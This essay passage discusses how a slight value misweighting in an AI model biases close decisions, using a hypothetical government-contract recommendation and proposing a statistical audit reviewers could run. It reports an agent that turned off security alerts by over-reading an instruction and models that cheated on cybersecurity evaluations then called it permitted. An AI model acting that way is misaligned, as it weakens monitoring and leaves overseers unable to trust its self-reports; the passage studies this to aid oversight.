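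Suppose developers want an AI to value both reliable services and the government's ability to replace providers, but it ends up giving reliability 10% too much weight. With the right weights, a three-year contract scores 45 for reliability and 55 for replaceability, for a total of 100. An eight-year contract scores 70 and 28, for a total of 98. The extra weight changes the totals to 104.5 and 105, so the AI recommends eight years. It truthfully explains that reliability was the deciding factor. Its drafts, visible reasoning and internal activity all support the explanation, and it would recommend the same term for a rival.

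Something like this may already happen on a small scale. OpenAI describes an agent that turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. If someone had asked the agent whether it was following instructions, it might sincerely have said yes. When models in the AISI study were asked about their own rule-breaking, they called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as permitted, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but that doesn't make their answers more useful to an auditor.

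The 10% error changes only close decisions, so reviewers would find each one defensible, but it pushes them all in the same direction. Reviewers could pick out 40 close decisions in a constitution and count how many favor reliability over replaceability. If the AI had no bias and the decisions were independent, 30 or more would favor reliability only about one time in a thousand. To use this test, reviewers would have to recognize which decisions were close and suspect the right pair of values. Reviewers who overvalued reliability themselves would probably see nothing wrong with the result.

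A sincere designer would at least be easier to correct. If reviewers showed it the count and told it to give reliability less weight, it would have no reason to resist or to hide the same preference in its next draft.
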